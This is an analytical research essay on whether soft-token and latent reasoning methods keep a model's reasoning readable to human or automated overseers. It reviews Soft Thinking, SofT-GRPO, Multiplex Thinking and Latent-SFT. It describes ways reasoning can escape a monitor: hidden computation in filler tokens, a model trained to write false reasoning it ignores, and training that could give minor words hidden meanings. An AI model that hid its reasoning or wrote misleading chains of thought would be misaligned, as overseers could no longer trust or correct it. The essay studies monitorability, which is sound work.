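If the model relies almost entirely on the most probable word in each mixture, the top-1 text is a good readout of a Soft Thinking run. An overseer could read it much like an ordinary chain of thought from greedy decoding and would lose little by ignoring the other words. But the mixture would then also add little to the reasoning, so it is hard to get both parallel exploration and a readable top-1 text.

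If the other words matter, the top-1 text still shows which words were most probable, but it can leave out why. A reader might see the argument change direction without any explanation in the preceding text. The full list of words and their weights would help if the reader knew how the model combined them. A mixture of 60% "add" and 40% "multiply" would mean something different under path summation, the geometric average and Marro and colleagues' new meanings.

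For plain Soft Thinking without extra training, the evidence suggests that the model relies on the most probable word at most steps, partly because most mixtures contain little else. The evidence is weakest for the minority of steps where the probabilities are close, which is where a model would choose between approaches, if it does so at all. The studies by Wu, Rizvi-Martel and Backour also did not test Mixture of Inputs or CoTS. In those methods, the sampled word usually has most of the weight but may not be the one the context favours, so it is less certain that the model acts on the printed word.

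## What does a list of weighted words tell a reader, and what does it leave out?

The top-1 text of a Soft Thinking run reads much like ordinary prose. The other words and their weights could add what prose lacks, such as which alternatives came close and how confident the model was. So the list could be worth reading even though QwQ-32B seems to follow the most probable word at most steps.

### Multiplying 43 by 34

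Zhang and colleagues illustrate their claim of readability with one multiplication, 43 × 34. Anyone who can multiply can follow both the ordinary reasoning and the top-1 text of the Soft Thinking run. In the ordinary reasoning, which takes 157 tokens, the model splits 34 into 30 and 4, computes 43 × 3 = 129 and adds a zero to get 1,290, then computes 43 × 4 = 172 and adds the two results to get 1,462. The Soft Thinking run takes 96 tokens, and its top-1 text contains a stated plan to split by place value, the products 43 × 4 = 172 and 43 × 30 = 1,290, and their sum.

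The example's figure plots the three leading tokens at each step. At steps 36 and 37, the weights are split between multiplying by 4 and by 30, with 4 ahead, and at step 42 the model multiplies by 4. The full list would show a reader that multiplying by 30 was a close alternative, which the top-1 text leaves out. That hint would be correct, because the model multiplies by 30 straight afterwards. The list is easy to interpret here because both candidates are real options in the problem.

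However, the choice only affects the order of the two multiplications. Both are needed, and the answer is 1,462 in either order, so the weights wouldn't help a reader catch a mistake. They also do little to help a reader predict the next steps, because anyone who has just seen the model split 34 into place values already expects both multiplications.

Zhang and colleagues also write that the model multiplies by 4 because 4 has the higher weight. That may be true, but the figure shows only that the multiplication followed the higher weight. Swapping the two weights and checking whether the model then started with 30 would test the claim.

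The shorter text also contains less of the working. A reader of the ordinary version can check 129 before accepting 1,290, but the soft version gives 1,290 without that intermediate step. In Emmons and colleagues' terms, the soft text is just as legible but has slightly lower coverage. With one run of each kind, the difference could easily be chance.

A worked example can show that a list is sometimes readable, but measuring how often it helps would take a study with readers. One group could see only the top-1 text, another the text with its lists, and a third the same text and lists but with the lower-weighted words replaced by words from another run. All three would predict the model's next step or final answer. If the second group did no better than the third, the lists would look informative without helping readers.

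### The same list for written reasoning

A model that reasons in ordinary text also computes a next-token distribution at every step, and the software can save the leading probabilities before it picks a token. If a model worked out 43 × 34 in ordinary text, the saved record would probably show 4 and 30 both among the leading candidates at a similar point. So an overseer can get lists of weighted words without soft tokens.

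Soft Thinking differs by feeding the whole list back into the model, so the lower-weighted words can affect what follows. But the model doesn't seem to respond to them strongly enough to make them more important to read.

The lists from written reasoning are easier to interpret in one respect, because each depends on a single text that the reader can see. In a soft run, the list also depends on earlier blends, so it can mix continuations of "4" and "30" without showing which continuation belongs to which number.

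Written reasoning also lets an overseer explore an alternative. If the overseer sees that "30" was nearly chosen instead of "4", they can substitute it, let the model continue, and read the result as plain text. The same substitution works in a soft run, but the continuation is again a series of mixtures.

### Doubts about wording

A next-token distribution covers ways to continue the text, which may not correspond to different ways to solve the problem. Two phrasings of one plan can split the weight, for instance if the next sentence could begin with either "So" or "Then". Different plans can also begin with the same words. "First, I'll multiply 43 by 4" and "First, I'll multiply 43 by 30" are identical up to the last number, so the list for each earlier word could put nearly all its weight on one option even if the choice of product were still open. How evenly the weight is split therefore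 doesn't prove whether the model is representing one plan or several.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues ran QwQ-32B with Soft Thinking on five problems. For each problem, they show the three leading predictions at the step where replacing the soft token with its top-1 token changed the model's predictions most, and at the step where it changed them least. When the predictions were uncertain, the candidates tended to be prepositions or punctuation marks rather than the key quantities or objects in the problem. One example is a blend of "(" and "{". They describe this as uncertainty about syntax, and suggest that useful parallel exploration would have to involve whole strategies.

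We can't estimate how common such mixtures are from ten steps in five hand-picked problems. But the steps chosen were those with the largest change, where the lesser words had the most influence. If mixtures held competing ideas, those steps would be a good place to find them.

Punctuation can also affect meaning. In mathematics, "{" can open a set and "(" an ordered pair, so a mixture of the two could reflect a choice of typesetting in one sentence and a choice between mathematical objects in another. The reader has to use the surrounding text to tell the difference, and that text may also come from mixtures.

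The multiplication example fits this picture. Apart from the choice between 4 and 30, Zhang and colleagues point to steps 1–3, 13–14 and 18–20, where the weights are more even, and interpret these as the model considering several viable paths. But going by the printed text, all of those steps fall in the opening sentence, which introduces the plan to break the numbers into place values. Some of the uncertainty there may be about the method, since there are other ways to multiply 43 by 34, but much of it is probably about how to word the sentence.

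The entries in a list may also be only fragments. Marro and colleagues note that Llama 3 treats a two-digit number as one token, while Llama 2 splits it into digits. If a model like Llama 2 were choosing between 4 and 30, the list would show "4" and "3", and a reader would have to guess that "3" was the start of "30" rather than "34" or "300".

Saved probabilities from written reasoning would have all of these problems too. But when written reasoning could continue with any of several brackets, the software picks one and uses only that one as the next input. Soft Thinking feeds a blend of the candidates into the next step, which may be why CoTS turns mixing off for some formatting tokens.

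### Work inside the layers

Zhang and colleagues found that during the exact calculations in the 43 × 34 run, the weights fell almost entirely on one token. The list at such a step might show the first digit of 172 with a weight near 100%. It doesn't show how the model multiplied 43 by 4, because that happened in the layers, before the result was converted into weights over the vocabulary.

A soft token doesn't show what the model's earlier layers computed, and neither does an ordinary written token, because both come from the distribution after the last layer. Later positions can use some of those intermediate results through attention, even if those results never appear as a word or a weight.

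Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested how much models gain from extra tokens whose text is irrelevant to the problem. They gave 13 models short problems, such as multiplying two four-digit numbers, and made them answer without any written reasoning. In some runs, a filler sequence, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, stood between the question and the answer. The sequence was the same for every question, so a reader could learn nothing about a particular problem from it.

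Several models did better with the filler. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 71.8% to 81.8% on the multiplications and from 45.8% to 57.0% on problems with five to seven nested arithmetic operations. The filler also helped it with a second task that left no trace in the text. When told to withhold odd products, it did so correctly in 44.5% of cases with the filler and 33.5% without, and it was no less accurate on the products it did give.

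The gains varied a lot between models. Counting from 1 to 100 didn't help Qwen3-235B with the multiplications, but some other sequences did. The largest gain, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is doubtful because that model had to generate the filler itself, and the answers included in the score may have been a favourable selection.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from extra work on the problem. In one multiplication test with Qwen3-235B, the filler still helped when Baherwani and colleagues blocked it from receiving any information about the question, so the model can't have been using the filler to work on that question. Filler changes the positions of later tokens and how attention is spread over the text, and either could affect the answer. There is better evidence of hidden work on a task of counting variables in computer code. The researchers trained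 simple classifiers to predict the correct answer from the hidden states at the filler positions, and from layer 15 upwards the classifiers did better with a helpful filler than with a weak one. However, the model doesn't necessarily use the information that a classifier can extract.

Soft tokens would not make this kind of work visible. If the software had printed the full distribution at every filler position, the lists would presumably have shown little except the next number in the count, such as 58 after 57.

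Only so much work can stay hidden in this way, because a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the loop. QwQ-32B has 64 layers, so in a calculation with hundreds of dependent steps it would have to put some intermediate results into its tokens. Extra positions allow more work in parallel but don't lengthen the chain of layers. Hidden work is therefore more of a problem for short calculations and simple checks than for long arguments, in both written and soft reasoning.

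### Blends that act like neither word

The remaining gaps come from the mixing itself. A blend has no usual meaning, so a reader can only guess at one from the words in it. When a model instead reads back one whole token, the reader knows what that word usually means, even if the model has done other work that the token doesn't show.

The natural guess is that a blend of two words acts partly like one and partly like the other. Marro and colleagues tested this by replacing a word in a short prompt with a point on the line between the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas", then gradually moving the point from one end to the other. When they asked Llama 3 whether the blend was red, the answer shifted smoothly from yes to no, but when they asked whether it was a fruit, the answer stayed yes throughout. Both results fit the guess.

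When asked for the most common colour of a near-even blend of "apples" and "bananas", Llama 3, Gemma 1 and Mistral answered "green", and Gemma 2 partly did. A reader who saw the two words listed with equal weights would expect red or yellow. Asking the model to repeat the word wouldn't have revealed the surprise either, because its leading answers were all related to apples or bananas.

Marro and colleagues conclude that these models represent a fruit between apples and bananas whose colour is neither red nor yellow. A simpler explanation may be that "green" is a moderately likely answer for both words, since apples and unripe bananas are often green, whereas "red" is very unlikely for bananas and "yellow" is very unlikely for apples. If the blend's scores are the average of the scores for the two words, the softmax favours the answer that suits both, as in Backour's analysis. The table shows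 this effect for an equal blend, using made-up probabilities.

| Colour | "Apples" alone | "Bananas" alone | Plain average | Result of averaging the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 80% | 1% | 40.5% | 28.4% |
| Green | 19% | 9% | 14.0% | 41.5% |
| Yellow | 1% | 90% | 45.5% | 30.1% |

On this account, the model can answer "green" without a concept of a new fruit. The difference hardly matters to a reader, because the list points to the wrong answer either way. But if the simpler account is right, a reader could predict such cases by looking for continuations that suit every word in the mixture.

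Marro and colleagues also blended the logical operators "AND" and "OR". A point between them behaved like a fuzzy operator, with results between true and false. This is weak evidence, because the models often got the ordinary operators wrong too. But such a blend could matter in a proof, because a reader who saw equal weights on "and" and "or" might think the choice between them was still open, when the next step used the blend as an operator of its own.

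The effect of a weight also depends on the model. Across 50 pairs of objects, the answers of Llama 2 and Gemma 2 tended to change more abruptly along the line than those of the other models. A weight of 40% could therefore make a clear difference in one model and almost none in another. Readers would have to learn how each model responds to weights before interpreting its lists.

Researchers placed all of these blends in short questions, whereas Soft Thinking's mixtures come from the model's own predictions. One word is usually far ahead in those mixtures, so an equal blend of two nouns may be rare. When Backour gave the largest share to one word and smaller shares to two others, the answer nearly always followed the leading word. Surprises like "green" are most likely when two candidates are close, which is also when a reader has most reason to look beyond the top-1 text.

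### When the nearest words describe something else

*Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) showed that a vector's effect can differ greatly from what its nearest words mean. The paper studied learned prompts, which are short series of vectors placed in front of a model's input. Training adjusts only these vectors, leaving the model unchanged, until the model performs some task well. Researchers usually read such a prompt by replacing each vector with the token whose embedding has the highest dot product with it.

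Khashabi and colleagues trained prompts to do one task while reading as a text about something else. If $p$ is the learned prompt, $L$ its length and $t$ the series of embeddings for the chosen text, training minimizes

$$\text{task loss}(p) + \gamma\,\frac{\lVert p - t\rVert^2}{L}.$$

The first term rewards good performance, and the second keeps the vectors close to the chosen words. The setting $\gamma$ controls the balance between them and was 0.01 in the main tests. The 62 texts were instructions for unrelated tasks and random sentences from a large text collection. The table gives averages for GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. Overlap measures how closely the nearest words matched the chosen text.

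| Task | Accuracy, free prompt | Accuracy, prompt tied to an irrelevant text | Overlap with that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two ratings | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five ratings | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer required | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

One prompt sorted news stories by topic but read, word for word, as an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another rated film reviews but read almost exactly like a line of computer code. Tying a prompt to a correct description of its task lowered accuracy by about 1.5% on average, much the same as tying it to irrelevant text.

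Khashabi and colleagues explain this by pointing out that each token is the nearest word to a whole region of vectors, and that a deep network can respond very differently to two points in the same region. The loss of accuracy on two-way classification of film reviews fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.2% in the largest, which has 1.5 billion parameters. These results are weak evidence about today's models.

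A soft token's list of weighted words contains more information than the word nearest its vector. With the toy embeddings, 50% "add", 30% "multiply" and 20% "divide" gives the vector $(0.3, 0.3)$, which is equally close to "add" and "multiply", even though the list gives "add" clearly more weight. The GPT-2 results are therefore a direct concern for methods that turn vectors back into words, such as CIPHER, and less of a concern for a reader who has all the words and weights.

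Khashabi and colleagues' experiment shows that readable words near a vector are no evidence of what the vector does. They suggest that the same problem applies to lists of probabilities, since every such list corresponds to a weighted average of embeddings, but they didn't test this and it doesn't necessarily follow. Their training could move a vector anywhere, whereas a soft token has to be a mixture of token embeddings. Plain Soft Thinking also has no training that could make a mixture's effect differ from what its words suggest.

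Written words can mislead as well. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B to write reasoning that would lead a model without this training to the wrong answer, while still answering correctly itself. It learned to state the right answer, write a word such as "wait", and continue with false reasoning that it ignored. A reader who believed the reasoning would have been wrong about which words affected the answer. With ordinary text, though, the reader can at least see every token the model received, and test a token's effect by deleting it.

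### How much a mixture could carry

A count of the possible inputs gives an upper limit on how much a single step could pass on. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues give QwQ-32B's vocabulary as 151,643 tokens, so one written token can carry at most $\log_2 151{,}643 \approx 17.2$ bits. A soft token of fifteen words has a far higher limit. There are about $4\times10^{65}$ ways to choose the words, which is worth 218 bits. The fourteen free weights, at 16 bits each, add at most 224:

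$$\log_2\binom{151{,}643}{15} + 14\times16 \approx 218 + 224 = 442\ \text{bits}.$$

This is as much information as 26 written tokens could carry. The vector the model receives can hold all of it, since its 5,120 numbers of 16 bits each total 81,920 bits. For a mixture of only two words, the same calculation gives about 49 bits.

The count shows how many different messages are possible, but not whether a model uses them. Most written tokens are easy to predict, so they carry far less than 17 bits. Soft tokens probably fall even further below their limit, since a model that barely responds to the second word can't get much information from the third decimal place of that word's weight.

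A saved record contains all of these bits, so the difficulty is interpreting them. Someone who reads only the top-1 text sees at most 17 of the 442 bits. Even with the full list, a reader still has to decide whether the difference between 43% and 41% of the weight on a word matters.

A long written trace also has spare capacity. Ten thousand tokens can carry up to 172,000 bits, much more than anyone needs to explain the solution to a competition problem, and some of the excess could hold information a reader would miss. But written words get their meanings from human language, which the reader shares. People have no shared convention for what small differences in weight mean, so if a model came to rely on them, a reader could learn their meaning only by experiment.

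## Do mixtures stay readable once a model is trained to think with them?

The models in the experiments so far were given mixtures only after training, so nothing in their training encouraged them to use the less probable words. Training a model on mixtures could encourage it to use them.

Most of the training methods use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question many times, a program checks each final answer, and an update makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely, regardless of what the words mean. Suppose that adding 5% of "divide" to a mixture helps the model keep track of a remainder. Training would reinforce the habit, and "divide" would start to appear in mixtures where no division is coming. A reader would see "divide", which does affect the model's reasoning, and wrongly conclude that the model was about to divide.

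There are also reasons to expect words to keep their meanings. Training starts from a model that already uses words with their ordinary meanings, it often lasts only a few hundred or a few thousand updates, and the model still has to write its answer in ordinary text. Methods that tie the inputs more tightly to the vocabulary leave less room for new meanings.

Nobody seems to have measured this directly, by checking whether people or a monitor can use the lists to predict what a trained model does next. The available evidence comes from accuracy, entropy, a few printed examples and tests that remove the mixtures.

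### Mixing a few sampled words

The methods closest to ordinary writing mix only a few words drawn from the next-token distribution. In *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens*, Jain and Rappazzo (2025) describe a family of these methods, which they call mixture-of-token generation. At each step, the software draws $k$ words and combines their embeddings, weighting them equally, randomly or by their rescaled probabilities. As in Soft Thinking, the mixing can stop once the end-of-thinking marker is the most probable token.

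Their training method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces those that beat the group's average. In ordinary reasoning, each step has one word to reinforce. When a step is a mixture, the update can reinforce either one word drawn from it or every word in it. Reinforcing every word is the most direct way to give the minor words a new role.

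Jain and Rappazzo tested two versions on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using ten tasks from Reasoning-Gym, a collection of reasoning problems. They report gains of 5–35% over ordinary tokens on seven of the ten tasks, and similar accuracy with half as many attempts per question. The hidden states also had higher entropy, which they connect with keeping more alternatives available. But entropy could also rise because the model has more trouble interpreting its inputs.

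Most of the sampling rules they list draw $k$ different words, so the mixture contains $k$ words even when the model is nearly certain of one. If the top word has a probability of 99% and the software weights two words equally, an improbable word makes up half of the input. A reader would wrongly conclude that the two words were about equally likely. Weighting the words by probability avoids this.

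Jain and Rappazzo acknowledge that it is difficult to reward reasoning for its content or coherence, for example when another language model acts as judge. A mixed chain has no single text to judge. As a possible workaround, they suggest drawing one word from each mixture and rewarding the resulting text. This text would be readable, but rewarding it would improve the mixed reasoning only if the text corresponds to that reasoning.

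In *Multiplex Thinking*, Tang, Dong and colleagues (2026) draw the words independently, so the same word can come up more than once. They used three draws in most tests. With "add" at 60%, "multiply" at 30% and "divide" at 10%, all three draws agree 24% of the time, two agree 65% of the time, and all three differ 11% of the time. If the draws are "add", "add" and "multiply", the plain average is two thirds "add" and one third "multiply". When the leading word has a probability of 95%, all three draws agree about 86% of the time, and the input is then an ordinary token.

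By default, the method also weights the drawn words by the model's own probabilities. The printed formula for this weighting appears to contain a mistake. When all three draws pick the same word, it triples the word's embedding, but Tang and colleagues describe such steps as equivalent to ordinary tokens.

The probability of a mixture is the product of the probabilities of its draws, and GRPO reinforces every drawn word when the answer is correct. The table shows the average accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on six mathematics benchmarks.

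| Reasoning | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens | 35.8% | 37.7% |
| Mixtures of three draws | 40.5% | 41.6% |

Mixtures already scored higher than ordinary tokens before training, and training then added 1.1 points for mixtures and 2.0 for ordinary tokens. If the model had learned a valuable new use for the extra words, we would expect mixtures to have gained more. But the training lasted only 300 updates, so a longer run might give a different result.

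The limit of 4,096 tokens per response also affects the comparison. When Tang and colleagues raised the limit to 5,120 for the untrained model with ordinary tokens, the model's average rose from 35.8% to 39.6%. So the mixtures are ahead partly because they shorten the reasoning, and the limit cuts it off less often.

Plain averaging scored 41.3% after training, almost the same as weighting the words by probability. Tang and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from including several words, not from their proportions. If they trained the two versions separately, as seems likely, the result shows that a model can learn with either rule, but not that a trained model would ignore a change in the weights.

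They also print part of a run with all the drawn words, which is the most direct look at what these mixtures contain. The problem is to count the ways six cars can line up in three lanes. At many steps, the drawn words agree. Where they differ, they are often just different wordings, such as "approach" and "arrive", "ways" and "arrangements", or "break" and "parse". One step, in a clause about the order in which the cars arrive, seems to combine "matters" with "is", as in "is fixed". That could affect the solution, because the count depends on whether order matters.

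All of these words fit the problem, so a reader could follow the run about as well as one from a model without this training, and would find the same kind of uncertainty about wording. Tang and colleagues interpret the split steps as decision points where plausible continuations compete, but most of the visible examples look less important than that. Because this is a single selected run, it can't show how often the lists mislead readers.

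Training also left the mixtures about as spread out as before. The average entropy of the next-token distribution fell by 6.0% with three draws, compared with 9.4% for ordinary tokens.

### Credit for words with almost no weight

SofT-GRPO, the method of Zheng and colleagues, trains on the whole distribution with Gumbel noise, so every input stays in the convex hull. The update treats the noisy scores as the model's choices. If $g_k = \log p_k + \varepsilon_k$ is the saved score of token $k$, where $\varepsilon_k$ is its random number, the log-likelihood of that score is

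$$-(g_k-\log p_k)-\exp\!\big(-(g_k-\log p_k)\big).$$

The saved scores stay fixed while training changes the probabilities. As $\log p_k$ increases, this expression initially changes at the rate $1-e^{-\varepsilon_k}$. A correct answer therefore pushes up the probability of every word that had a positive random number and pushes down the probability of those that had a negative one.

In the earlier Gumbel example, "add", "multiply" and "divide" had random numbers of 0.2, 1.4 and 0.3, and the mixture was 26% "add", 73% "multiply" and 1% "divide". If the answer is correct, the pushes are 0.18, 0.75 and 0.26. Because the probabilities must also sum to one, the three words' scores change in the proportions −0.54, +0.40 and +0.14. Probability therefore moves away from "add", which supplied about a quarter of the input, and partly towards "divide", which supplied only 1%.

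On a single attempt, this is largely luck. The average of $1-e^{-\varepsilon_k}$ is zero, so if a word's weight makes no difference to the answer, the pushes on it cancel out over many attempts. If a little extra "divide" does help, the pushes don't fully cancel and "divide" becomes more probable. An ordinary token update reinforces only the word the model wrote, but SofT-GRPO can reinforce "divide" for the effect it has at 1% of the weight, whether or not that effect has anything to do with division.

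The accuracy results give little sign that trained models use mixtures in a powerful new way. On models from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, SofT-GRPO beat ordinary GRPO by 0.13 points on pass@1 (the average accuracy of single attempts) and by 2.19 points on pass@32 (the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts). Randomized soft tokens without training also helped most when a model had many attempts.

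The reasoning didn't get shorter either. *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model used an average of 6,517 tokens per question after SofT-GRPO and 5,298 after ordinary GRPO. If each mixture had come to replace several written words, one would expect fewer tokens.

Neither result shows whether the lists are still readable. A model could keep the same accuracy while changing how it uses the lower-weighted words in each mixture. To test this, researchers could replace every mixture with its top-1 token, before and after training, and compare the drops in accuracy. A larger drop after training would show that the model had come to depend on the other words. Replacing those words with different ones at the same weights would then show whether it matters which words they are.

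### Noise that no mixture can match

The method in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* averages over the whole vocabulary and then adds random Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the result. The noise is about a third as large as a typical embedding. If $h$ is the average embedding, $\tilde h$ the noisy vector that the model receives, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise, then

$$\log \pi(\tilde h)= -\frac{\lVert \tilde h-h\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}+\text{constant}.$$

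After a correct answer, training raises this value by moving $h$ towards $\tilde h$. The reward depends almost entirely on the answer, with 100 points if it is right and 10 if it is wrong but in the requested format.

Besides non-uniqueness, Zheng and colleagues object that the noisy vector may not match any mixture. A rough calculation supports this, even for mixtures of the whole vocabulary. Llama 3.2 3B, one of the models in the study, has about 128,000 tokens, each with an embedding of 3,072 numbers. If each embedding has length 1, the noise has length about 0.33, and the noisy vector extends about 0.33 in the direction of the noise. The embedding that extends furthest in that direction would typically reach only about 0.08. A weighted average can't extend further than its furthest member, so no mixture would match the noisy vector.

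The noise is random and has nothing to do with the problem, so it can't contain any of the model's reasoning. The model controls only the average, and the software can still save the list behind it. The saved list is an incomplete record of the input, but it leaves out only the noise.

The noise also limits how finely a model could use the weights. Its total length is large, but it is spread over thousands of dimensions, so along the line between two embeddings at right angles it typically has the same effect as moving about 0.4 percentage points of weight from one word to the other. The model could still distinguish a 60/40 mixture from a 55/45 one, but a code based on much smaller differences would be hard to learn.

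A bigger concern is how words gain probability. The push on a word's probability depends on how well its embedding lines up with the noise, $(\tilde h-h)\cdot e_k$. Suppose moving in some direction helps with algebra, and the embedding of "Tuesday" lies partly in that direction. Training could then put a little "Tuesday" into mixtures on algebra problems. In SofT-GRPO, a word gains probability because of random changes to its own weight, but here it can gain from noise that didn't come from changing any word's weight.

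There is good evidence that models trained on mixtures don't depend much on the minor words in them. The researchers trained two Llama models and one Qwen model, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and tested each with six ways of generating the reasoning. Ordinary tokens, which leave out the minor words, generally worked best at test time, even for the models trained on mixtures. These models can also run as ordinary text models, so readers don't need the lists of words in each mixture.

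The study also included "fuzzy" tokens, which are almost single words but have the same noise. The table shows results on MATH-500 with ordinary tokens at test time. The Llama 3B model was trained on MATH and the Llama 8B model on GSM8K.

| Training | Llama 3B, one greedy attempt | Llama 3B, pass@32 | Llama 8B, one greedy attempt | Llama 8B, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 82.0% | 44.4% | 79.8% |
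| Ordinary tokens | 49.1% | 78.7% | 20.2% | 45.4% |
| Fuzzy tokens | 48.5% | 81.5% | 44.6% | 83.1% |
| Soft tokens | 44.5% | 82.2% | 44.7% | 83.9% |

Training the 8B model with ordinary tokens on easy problems made it much worse at harder ones. Training with soft or fuzzy tokens mainly prevented this decline. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* presents these results as better generalization, but on single attempts the gain over the untrained model is at most 0.3 points. Since fuzzy tokens involve almost no mixing and work about as well as soft ones, the benefit probably comes more from the noise than from the additional words.

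Soft and fuzzy training also left the entropy of the next-token distributions close to that of the original Llama models, while ordinary training lowered it. This fits the idea that soft training changes the model less. If so, the lists should stay about as readable as before. But entropy doesn't depend on which words are in a list, so it can't show whether their meaning has changed.

The software does use the top-1 text, but only to decide when to stop reasoning. It records the most probable token at each step and ends the reasoning when this text finishes with "The final answer is:", a phrase from the prompt. A trained model therefore needs to keep at least that phrase intact to stop early. This is weak evidence about whether the rest of the text stays readable, and the runs were short, with at most 512 reasoning tokens.

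*Soft Teacher Forcing* (Fahes, Schmid and Arnab, 2026) reached a similar result without reinforcement learning. At each position in a written solution, the method blends the embedding of the correct word, in random proportions, with a soft token made from the model's own predictions. The model still has to predict the next word of the written solution, and the input stays inside the hull.

Suppose the solution says "add" and the model predicted 60% "add", 30% "multiply" and 10% "divide". An equal blend of the correct word and the prediction contains 80% "add", 15% "multiply" and 5% "divide", and the model has to continue as if it had read "add". This should often teach the model to discount the minor words rather than give them a new use.

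The method raised the accuracy of Gemma2-2B on GSM8K from 44.7% with normal training to 49.3%, and it also helped on three other mathematics datasets. Ordinary tokens again worked best at test time in most cases. When Fahes and colleagues trained the same model with Soft Thinking's own inputs, without blending in the correct word, its accuracy on GSM8K was still 44.7%. Mixtures seem to be more useful during training than at test time.

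### Categories that start as words

Soft Latent Thinking removes the vocabulary from the reasoning. *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts*, which introduced the method, gives two reasons for this. Calculating a probability for every token at every step takes a lot of compute, and a mixture of token embeddings limits the model to states that words can express.

The method replaces the vocabulary with eight categories per embedding dimension, or 12,288 categories for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 24,576 for Llama 3.2 3B. One matrix turns the hidden state into a score for each category, and a softmax with Gumbel noise turns the scores into weights. A second matrix holds a vector for each category, and the method averages these vectors using the weights. The model goes back to its ordinary vocabulary for the answer.

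Each category starts as a word, because the researchers copy the rows of both matrices from the most frequent tokens in a set of mathematical reasoning texts. The top 5,000 tokens account for about 99% of all occurrences in those texts. Reinforcement learning with the SofT-GRPO objective then changes both matrices, and nothing keeps a category close to its original word. A category that began as "multiply" could come to respond to different hidden states, feed a different vector back into the model, or both.

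After training, a reader could still print each category's original word next to its weight. The list would look just like one from Soft Thinking, but the labels might no longer be correct. Researchers could measure how far training had moved each category's vector by computing its cosine similarity to the original embedding. No such measurements seem to be available, and even a high similarity wouldn't guarantee that the label was correct. Khashabi and colleagues' learned prompts performed one task while their nearest words described another, and training can move vectors freely here too.

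These inputs can be off-vocabulary in a more worrying way than the noisy ones. Gaussian noise moves an input to a random point outside the hull, whereas training selected the position of a learned category because it helped, so the part that no word can express may belong to the reasoning.

At least one word, the end-of-thinking marker, keeps its function. The Qwen-based model stops reasoning when the input vector is close enough to the marker's embedding. In early checks, the cosine similarity usually stayed below 0.2 during the reasoning and rose sharply near the end. Training can easily preserve this similarity because the run depends on it, whereas the run doesn't depend on similarity to a word like "multiply".

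The table shows average results on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Untrained, ordinary tokens | 58.09% | 80.54% | 83.23% |
| | GRPO, ordinary tokens | 61.28% | 80.16% | 82.39% |
| | SofT-GRPO | 61.39% | 83.54% | 85.18% |
| | Soft Latent Thinking | 57.32% | 82.66% | 86.22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Untrained, ordinary tokens | 25.79% | 50.61% | 56.26% |
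| | GRPO, ordinary tokens | 32.60% | 52.35% | 55.32% |
| | SofT-GRPO | 32.83% | 54.96% | 57.06% |
| | Soft Latent Thinking | 26.58% | 54.28% | 60.70% |

The learned categories do best when a model gets 32 attempts. On single attempts, they do much worse than SofT-GRPO on both models, and on the Qwen-based model they do slightly worse than ordinary text without any training. The abstract's claim of a consistent improvement for any number of attempts doesn't hold against SofT-GRPO at 1 or 16. Anyone who needs one good answer would save compute on each step but lose readable words and accuracy.

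### Bringing hidden reasoning back to words

*LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Latent-SFT, which trains a model to replace written reasoning with a shorter series of hidden steps. Coconut does this too, but Latent-SFT turns every hidden state into a mixture of word embeddings before the model reads it.

Training has two stages. In the first, the software cuts a written solution into short segments, such as two tokens each, and inserts a placeholder after each one. A copy of the model computes a hidden state at the placeholder from the text before it. The software projects this state onto the vocabulary and builds a soft token from the result. The model then has to write the rest of the solution from the question and the soft tokens so far, without seeing the earlier segments. Each soft token therefore has to contain whatever the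 rest of the solution needs from its segment.

In the second stage, the model learns to produce these soft tokens without seeing the written solution. The loss combines the KL divergence between the list from the first stage and the model's next-token distribution with the usual loss on the answer. Gumbel noise varies the target lists so that the model doesn't memorize them. The embeddings stay frozen, so the vector for "multiply" is the same before and after training, even if the layers learn to process it differently.

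Deng and colleagues also trained a version that feeds back the raw hidden states. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of reasoning steps in brackets.

| Model and benchmark | Written reasoning | Raw hidden states | Mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, average of four easy datasets | 53.8% (56.5) | 47.7% (10.1) | 55.8% (10.3) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 73.8% (2,766) | 67.8% (698) | 79.8% (759) |
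| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 17.7% (4,016) | 7.8% (1,509) | 19.2% (1,484) |

The comparison with written reasoning is unreliable for the larger model because all methods had a limit of about 4,000 tokens. Written reasoning averaged 4,016 tokens on AIME, so most runs must have reached the limit. The comparison with raw hidden states is more convincing because both kinds of run were short, and mixtures scored 12 points higher on MATH-500. This is evidence against the idea that the vocabulary limits a model's reasoning, at least in models that began with ordinary text. The single-attempt results for Soft Latent Thinking suggest the same.

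Deng and colleagues call the result a "structured, interpretable process", and they offer the nearest thing to a readability test for a trained method. Their score is the average number of tokens per soft step that appear both in the corresponding part of the written solution and among the step's $K$ most probable words. Writing one solution token per step would score 1, so a higher score means that the lists contain more of the solution than that. Nearly every problem in the GSM8K test set scored above 1. Doubling the length of the segments nearly doubled the score.

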